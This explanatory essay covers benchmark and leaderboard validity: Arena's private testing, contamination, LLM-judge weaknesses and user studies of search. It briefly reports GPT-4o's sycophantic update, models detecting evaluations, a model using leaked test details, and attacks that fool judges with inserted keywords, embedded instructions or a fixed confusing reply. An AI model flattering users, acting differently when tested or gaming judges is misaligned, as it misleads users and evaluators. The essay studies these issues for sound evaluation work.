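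| Equal variants tested | Average excess of the best score, 1,000 votes each | Same, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

An excess of 22 points turns an even match into an apparent win rate of 53 percent. That difference is small to a user, but it can decide the ranking when several models have similar scores. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is only noise. This is true, but a company that can choose which score to publish can benefit from the noise by publishing the higher one.

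Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is good, and a company that releases the truly better version has earned the higher score. But that version is better for the people who vote on Arena, and not necessarily for anyone else.

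The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena points out that these gains depend on how much the simulated variants differ, a setting the researchers chose. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

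Arena also says, correctly, that the excess disappears as new votes arrive, but this takes time. If a model starts 14 points too high after 3,000 private votes and then collects 9,000 public ones, the combined score is still 3.5 points too high. Counting only votes cast after the company has chosen the model would remove the whole excess at once.

### Practising on the voters' questions

A company that enters more models also sees more of the visitors' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data. The data is useful for training because some prompts recur, and about 7 percent of those from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) likewise warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

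Singh and colleagues measured the benefit by training three copies of a small model on different data mixtures and testing them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. An LLM judge compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
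| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The flat exam scores, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting, are weak evidence for it, because a model can become more helpful in conversation without answering more exam questions correctly. Arena adds that no human voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show how far the training would move a model on the real leaderboard. It does show that training on the site's prompts greatly improves a model's answers to similar prompts, at least as scored by an LLM judge.

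Scores can also go out of date. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 24 to 44 percent. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to visitors, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A model that has stopped collecting votes keeps a score based on the older mixture of prompts, and the Bradley–Terry model does not account for the change. In a simulation with four models, withdrawing one halfway through changed the order of the others.

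### Arena's rules in late 2026

Arena has adopted some of the critics' proposals. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that wants an early score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the right one. The model must stay available for at least 30 days, and the company cannot stop Arena from testing a public model once testing has begun. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. The April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let companies choose the standing instructions for their public models, but the current version omits that sentence.

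Since September 2025, Arena has labeled privately tested models "preliminary" until they have enough votes cast after their release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena had originally planned such a label only for companies that tested more than ten variants at once.

Companies may still test several variants in private, with no fixed limit, and Arena reports those results only to them. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and suggested a maximum of three variants at a time. Leaderboard readers still can't tell whether a model was a company's only entry or the best of thirty. If Arena published just the number of variants, without the withdrawn scores, readers could make a rough correction with the table above.

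Attackers can also manipulate the votes. In 2025 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker could identify which model had written an answer more than 95 percent of the time, even though the site hides the names. In a simulated copy of the site, about a thousand dishonest votes were enough to change the ranking. Arena now discards votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

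### Test questions in the training data

Nobody trained the keyword search engines of TREC's early years on text from the web, so publishing old topics and labels did little harm unless somebody deliberately used them. Language models learn from enormous amounts of web text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. This is called contamination. If a model can really answer a share $a$ of the questions and has memorised the answers to a random share $c$ of the test, it scores

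$$c+(1-c)\,a$$

A model that can answer 70 percent of a test's questions without memorisation, but has memorised a fifth of the test, scores 76 percent. It would beat an uncontaminated model that can answer 74 percent.

One way to detect contamination is to test models on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school mathematics problems. Some models were up to 8 percent less accurate on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems' text. The leading models at the time showed little sign of overfitting. Contamination can therefore change how models rank as well as their scores.

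Leaks have other signs too. GPT-5.2, for example, mentioned a detail that was missing from its SWE-bench problem but required by the hidden tests. An LLM judge that agrees closely with TREC's published labels may likewise have seen them in training, so it is safer to check judges against unpublished labels.

Keeping the questions secret helps, but even a secret set wears out, because testing a model on its developer's servers sends the questions to the developer. An evaluator can get the developer to promise not to keep them, or follow TREC and treat each set of questions as unseen only the first time it is used.

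### Long answers and repeated keywords

Developers can also raise a score by learning what raters like to see. Website owners did this early on by filling pages with popular search words to rank higher in search results. In 2024 Marwah Alaofi and colleagues found that many LLM judges could similarly be misled into rating irrelevant passages as relevant by inserting the query's words. Some judges also rated a passage as relevant when it contained an instruction to do so. In 2026 Yu and colleagues tested small open-weight judges by adding single misleading sentences, and found that these judges still had trouble with keywords.

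Length strongly affects comparisons of written answers. Yann Dubois and colleagues (2024) studied AlpacaEval, a test in which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with a fixed set from GPT-4. GPT-4 itself won 23 percent of the comparisons when asked to be brief and 64 percent when asked to be detailed. Correcting statistically for length narrowed the range to 42–52 percent.

Arena has used a similar correction for length and formatting since 2024. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

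$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B+\beta x)}}$$

Here $x$ is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and $\beta$, estimated from all the votes, is how much voters favour length. If A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with B, the exponent is 0.41 in size. If A's extra length accounts for 0.30 of this, the remaining 0.11 is the difference in strength, and A would win about 53 percent of comparisons between answers of equal length.

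The correction can be unfair to a good model, because the formula treats longer answers alike whether they are padded or more complete. The effect of style may also vary by task. In August 2025 Arena stopped applying the correction by default to its leaderboard for search-based answers while it studied the question.

In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from conversations in which a visitor chats with one model and then has to choose between two models' answers. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to correct for each bias, but such corrections work only for biases that somebody has noticed and measured.

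They may also fail against deliberate attacks. In 2024 Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues entered a program in AlpacaEval that gave every request the same irrelevant reply, written to confuse the judge. It won 86.5 percent of comparisons even after the correction for length. Evaluators can check for such weaknesses by adding a few fake competitors to every test, such as a program with one fixed reply, a copy of a real model with padded answers, and a program that repeats the words of the question. If any of them scores well, the judge needs fixing before anyone uses its ranking.

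### When the system recognises the test

A language model may detect that a prompt looks like a test and behave differently, perhaps more carefully than it would with a real user. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports increased signs that the model could detect when someone was evaluating it. The search engines TREC has usually tested don't raise this problem, because they rank documents the same way whether a query comes from a rater or a customer.

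## Does a better score mean that people are better served?

A higher benchmark score may not mean that a system serves its users better, even if the benchmark has correct labels, enough questions, an independent judge and honest entrants. It depends on the benchmark's validity, which is the degree to which its scores reflect the quality one cares about.

Search researchers have tested whether better scores mean better service by having people use search engines with higher and lower scores. Engines with much higher scores usually helped people more. Small differences in score often had no effect that the experiments could detect, partly because people work around a poor search engine. The most misleading results came from testing a task that few users had, and more data could not have corrected them.

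### Experiments that found no benefit

In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, Hersh, Turpin and colleagues first looked for a ranking formula that clearly beat an older standard one. On 14 topics from earlier TREC tasks, a formula related to BM25 raised average precision from 0.21 to 0.39, a gain of 81 percent. Twelve librarians and 12 graduate students then searched on six new topics in 1999, three with each formula. They had 20 minutes per topic to find as many different answers as they could, such as countries that import Cuban sugar.

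People found 33 percent of the known answers with the old formula and 39 percent with the new one. This relative gain of 18 percent was not statistically significant, and all of it came from the sugar topic. On a topic about declining birth rates, the new formula had quadrupled average precision, yet people did no better with it. Hersh and colleagues concluded that tests with and without users do not give the same results.

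Their figures fit the opposite conclusion about as well. The new formula gained 17.6 percent when scored without users on the same six topics, which is almost exactly what the users gained. A paired t-test on those published scores gives a p-value of about 0.24, so this gain wasn't significant either, and six topics are too few to show much by either method.

In *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*, Turpin and Scholer (2006) ran an experiment with 30 people and 50 topics. They built artificial lists of results with a mean average precision between 0.55 and 0.95, so they knew how good each list was. With the better lists, people found their first relevant document no faster, but in a second task they found slightly more relevant documents in five minutes. Thomas and colleagues overstate the result when they cite the experiment as showing no relation between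 precision and performance in either task.

A likely reason for the first result is that the measure didn't suit the task. Suppose a topic has ten relevant documents. One list puts them at ranks 1 to 10 and has an average precision of 1. Another puts them at every odd rank from 1 to 19 and scores 0.61. Someone who needs only one relevant document finds it at rank 1 in both lists.

The lists were also unusually good. A commenter on Tunkelang's *A Utilitarian View of IR Evaluation* (2008) objected that real TREC systems score far lower. The experiment therefore shows little about whether people benefit when a poor search engine becomes a decent one.

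### Experiments that found one

In *The Good and the Bad System*, Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues tested search engines with lower scores and a larger gap between them. They ran 56 TREC topics on three engines and kept the best and the worst engine for each topic. Average precision was 0.20 for the best engines and 0.05 for the worst. Each of 56 students then searched on eight topics, four with the best engine and four with the worst, without knowing which was which.

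| Average per topic | Bad engine | Good engine |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents saved in 7 minutes | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Minutes until the first one | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Queries typed | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

All these differences were significant, but they became less reliable as the gap between the engines narrowed. In the quarter of topics with the smallest relative gap, average precision was 0.14 for the good engine and 0.11 for the bad one. People saved 2.5 documents with the good engine and 2.3 with the bad one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Al-Maskari and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments may have missed real benefits because people vary so much.

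The study's design makes benefits easier to find than they would be in practice. The "good engine" was a different program on different topics, so nobody can install it. The three actual engines had average precisions of 0.09, 0.12 and 0.16, so a company that replaced one with another would gain much less. Satisfaction was also only weakly correlated with average precision, at 0.12, compared with 0.42 for the number of relevant documents saved.

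People can also make up for a bad search engine with extra work. Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010), in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, describe an experiment by Smith and Kantor in which 36 people used either a normal web search engine or one that hid the first 299 results. Both groups were about equally successful, but people with the worse engine typed more queries, so an evaluator who recorded only success would have missed the difference between the engines.

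Sanderson and colleagues showed crowd workers the top ten results from two real runs of a TREC web task, side by side, and asked which list they preferred. The study cost just under $60. One comparison in five was a trap in which one list came from an unrelated topic, and the researchers excluded the 46 workers who failed a trap. The other 296 preferred the list with the higher nDCG in 65 percent of pairs and the lower one in 27 percent, with ties in the rest.

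nDCG was best at detecting complete failure. When one list had nothing relevant in its top ten, workers agreed with nDCG about which list was better in 72 percent of pairs. When both lists had something relevant, they agreed in 58 percent and disagreed in 34 percent. In their comments, workers mentioned spam, dead links and unclear descriptions, none of which TREC's labels record.

Preferring one list to another isn't the same as being helped by it, as Sanderson and colleagues point out. These workers were imagining somebody else's need, and nobody checked whether either list would have let them meet it. Still, the experiments agree more than their conclusions suggest. A large gain in score is likely to help users if the measure suits the task. A gain of a few hundredths may be real but too small for users to notice.

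### Why TREC found that links didn't help

In 1999 TREC began testing whether the links between web pages could improve search. For the 2000 task, organisers chose 10 gigabytes of web pages with many links between sites. Even so, NIST records that no group showed a significant benefit from using the links, as in 1999. According to Thomas and colleagues, several teams concluded that links probably made results worse, although links are extremely helpful in web search.

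The trouble was TREC's task, in which raters accepted any page with information on the topic. Someone who types "Qantas" into a search engine often wants the airline's own site. Suppose one engine returns ten news articles about Qantas and puts the airline's home page 11th, while another puts the home page first, followed by nine of the articles. Both have perfect precision over the first ten results by TREC's criterion, but only the second engine's first ten include the page that a person checking in for a flight needs.

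*The Very Large Collection and Web Tracks* (Hawking and Craswell, 2004) describes a debate in April 2000 between TREC researchers and people from search companies, including Larry Page of Google. The companies argued that most web searches were not attempts to gather a range of relevant documents, as TREC assumed. In 2001 TREC added a task in which only the home page counted as correct, and links were highly beneficial. Links help with this task because the words people use when they link to a page often name it, even if the page itself has little text.

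TREC's earlier results were probably correct for the task it had set. More topics or more careful raters would only have made researchers surer of a conclusion that did not apply to the web. Similarly, a benchmark of exam questions could fail to measure a useful ability in a language model, such as asking what a user means, which earns no points if every question is already complete.

### Two gaps and six principles

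Thomas and colleagues distinguish two gaps. A score measures the gap between the system and the evaluation, but not the gap between the evaluation and what people want from the system. Most researchers try to close the first gap. In TREC's web task, a team could have closed it completely and still built a poor web search engine.

Thomas and colleagues say that when scores approach the maximum, improving the evaluation may be the only way left to improve the system. They give six principles for improving the evaluation. The table applies them to an invented case, a city's chatbot that answers tenants' questions about rent and eviction.

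| Principle | What the city could do |
|---|---|
| Define the target | Write down what a good answer achieves, such as a tenant who knows the right next step and its deadline |
| Check consistency with theory | Make sure that adding a correct and necessary fact never lowers the score |
| Check reliability | Score the same answers twice, then try other questions |
| Compare with related measures | See whether fewer tenants return with the same problem when scores rise |
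| Compare with the target | Have housing lawyers judge a sample, and damage some answers on purpose |
| Read individual cases | Look at answers on which the scores and the lawyers disagree |

The fourth principle is easy to misuse, because two measures can agree only because they share a bias. People tend to click on search results whose titles contain the words in their query. If a measure of relevance also scores such titles higher, it will agree with the clicks, even though neither is measuring relevance.

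Reliability checks can also bring surprises. At Bing, the results of experiments comparing two versions of the search engine differed by 20 percent depending on whether analysts averaged over interactions, sessions or people. Reading individual cases is slow, but researchers discovered by doing it that inserted keywords could fool LLM judges, even though the overall agreement figures had looked reasonable.

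### Damaging an answer on purpose

An evaluation can be tested by deliberately making a system's answers worse, which Thomas and colleagues call a controlled degradation. If a good answer and its damaged copy get the same score, the evaluation isn't measuring the kind of quality that was damaged. Making a system worse is easier than making it better by an exact amount, which nobody knows how to do.

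The city could try it on the LLM judge that marks its chatbot from 0 to 10. A housing lawyer picks 200 correct answers, and the evaluator makes four altered copies of each. The judge marks every version separately, without being told which is which. The results might look like this:

| Change | Original marked higher | Same mark | Copy marked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded, same meaning | 31 | 140 | 29 |
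| Five spelling mistakes added | 168 | 26 | 6 |
| Phone number for legal aid removed | 88 | 84 | 28 |
| Deadline to contest an eviction changed from 14 days to 40 | 49 | 118 | 33 |

The first row shows that when answers were only reworded, the judge changed its mark on 30 percent of them, about equally in each direction. Spelling mistakes nearly always changed the mark. The wrong deadline, which could lead to a tenant losing their home, made little more difference than the rewording. If the city used this judge to choose between chatbots, it would be choosing mostly by how polished their answers were.

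The obvious fix is to give the judge the housing rules and repeat the test. The evaluator can also vary how far the deadline is changed. Changing it to 15 days is almost as dangerous as changing it to 40, because a tenant who is one day late has still missed the real deadline. A judge that treats 15 as nearly right would need further instructions.

Someone has to confirm that each copy is worse, because cutting a paragraph can improve a rambling answer. The test also covers only the faults that the evaluator thought of. It still takes little expert time, since one expert's check of 200 answers supports hundreds of comparisons.

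Evaluators can also deliberately damage a whole system. Microsoft has degraded Bing's spelling correction and synonym handling to see whether its relevance labels reflected the harm, and has removed sources from a conversational system. The city could test its chatbot without access to the housing rules. If the overall score hardly fell, it would be of little use.

### When users approve of the wrong thing

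Asking real users may not settle what they want. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later, after users found it sycophantic. OpenAI said it was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train a model update, which weakened the influence of another signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The tests OpenAI used to decide on the release did not measure sycophancy, and it released the update on the basis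 of the users' approval.

Thomas and colleagues conclude that these ratings, although they came from real people with real needs, were not a valid measure of what OpenAI wanted. Suppose, for example, that 100 people describe a plan to a chatbot, and 40 of the plans are bad. A chatbot that praises every plan gets a thumbs-up from 90 people. An honest one gets a thumbs-up from 90 percent of the 60 people with good plans but only half of the 40 with bad plans, for a total of 74. Choosing the chatbot with more thumbs-up ratings would therefore select the one that praises every plan.

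Netflix had a similar problem when it tuned its recommendations to get more clicks. The company wanted subscribers to stay, and more clicks did not achieve that.

### Do scores predict usefulness in real work?

For search engines, Thomas and colleagues report broadly good correlations between standard measures and people's opinions in laboratory studies. There is less evidence for language models, and two of the best-known experiments found a wide gap between scores and how well people were served.

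In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full descriptions, the language models named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 35 percent, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they normally would. Some people didn't tell the model about important symptoms, and others didn't use a correct suggestion it gave them. Neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures.

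The research organisation METR reported in 2025 on 16 experienced programmers who worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether to allow AI tools. The programmers took 19 percent longer when the tools were allowed, but afterwards believed that the tools had made them about 20 percent faster.

Both experiments used models from 2024 or early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the far more capable tools of late 2026. Two of the lessons depend less on the model. A model's score doesn't measure how people interact with it, and people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps or hinders them. A company that wants to know whether a new model helps its staff can copy METR's design by randomly assigning tasks to the old model or the new one and measuring the time taken and the quality of the finished work.

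### What is harder for language models

People used search engines for more than one purpose even in 2000, but they use the same language model to write code, draft complaints and talk about a divorce. An overall score depends on how the evaluator weights these uses. Suppose model A succeeds on 80 percent of coding tasks and 60 percent of requests for advice, while model B manages 70 and 75 percent. If 70 percent of the test is coding, A wins by 74 to 71.5. If half the test is coding, B wins by 72.5 to 70. Purposes can also conflict within one request. A student who asks for the solution to an exercise wants the answer now but also wants to pass the exam later, and being given the answer could make that harder.

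Conversations are harder to score than single answers. A chatbot that begins by asking which city a tenant lives in may get a low mark for that reply, even if the question leads to the right advice in the next one. Adding up the marks for separate replies would therefore favour a chatbot that guesses instead of asking. Counting messages can also mislead, because a long conversation may mean that the user is interested or that the chatbot keeps misunderstanding. Smith and Kantor's experiment suggests recording effort and success together, since people may succeed only after rephrasing a question four times.

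People who rate an answer can't always see the harm it does. Thomas and colleagues note that users can be satisfied with incorrect answers and dissatisfied with correct ones. The tenant who received the wrong deadline has no reason to complain until day 15. A programmer may be happy with code that has a security hole affecting only the customers. An evaluator can have specialists check a sample, and can also ask users again a month later, when more of them know how things turned out. An LLM judge is not yet a safe substitute for the specialists. In Thomas and colleagues' experience, such judges detect spam well but seem poor at evaluating medical text.

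Human labels also go out of date faster than they did at TREC, where systems have returned ranked lists of documents for decades. Labels for one year's short text answers may be of little use for judging the next year's long replies with images and links.

### Can the second gap be closed?

Justin Zobel doubts that any measure can fully capture an aim such as helping someone. In *Measures of Measurements*, he writes that a system's ability to help users and the measurement of that ability are "only weakly connected", through assumptions that researchers may not know they are making. Thomas and colleagues report that he later used the word *karpos* for "the degree of success in achieving a qualitative aim", and argued that the gap between karpos and any measure cannot be closed.

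Thomas and colleagues accept that some gap will probably always remain. Even the person who asked the question can be inconsistent, as TREC's raters were. But Thomas and colleagues think Zobel leaves open how small the gap must be and how to measure it.

The difficulty with their reply is that measuring the gap requires a measure closer to the target, which is usually imperfect too. A housing lawyer's opinion is better than an LLM judge's, but it still doesn't measure what happens to the tenant. This matters less if the evaluator only has to make a particular decision. Microsoft, for example, has kept a collection of past Bing experiments. Specialists reviewed them in detail, using user studies and other evidence, to decide whether each change was good or bad for searchers. A new measure should be able to distinguish the good changes from the bad.

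A chatbot's developer could do the same. If the better version scored higher on a measure in 34 of 40 past comparisons, the measure is right about 85 percent of the time for changes of that kind. That may be accurate enough for choosing a friendlier greeting but not nearly enough for changing how the chatbot answers people in crisis. Developers also need to update the figure once they start tuning for the measure.

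Thomas and colleagues recommend using several measures that are as different as possible, because an improvement on most of them is more likely to be real. OpenAI had several measures in 2025 but still released an update that some expert testers had doubts about. A developer should also decide before the results arrive which measures can stop a release on their own.
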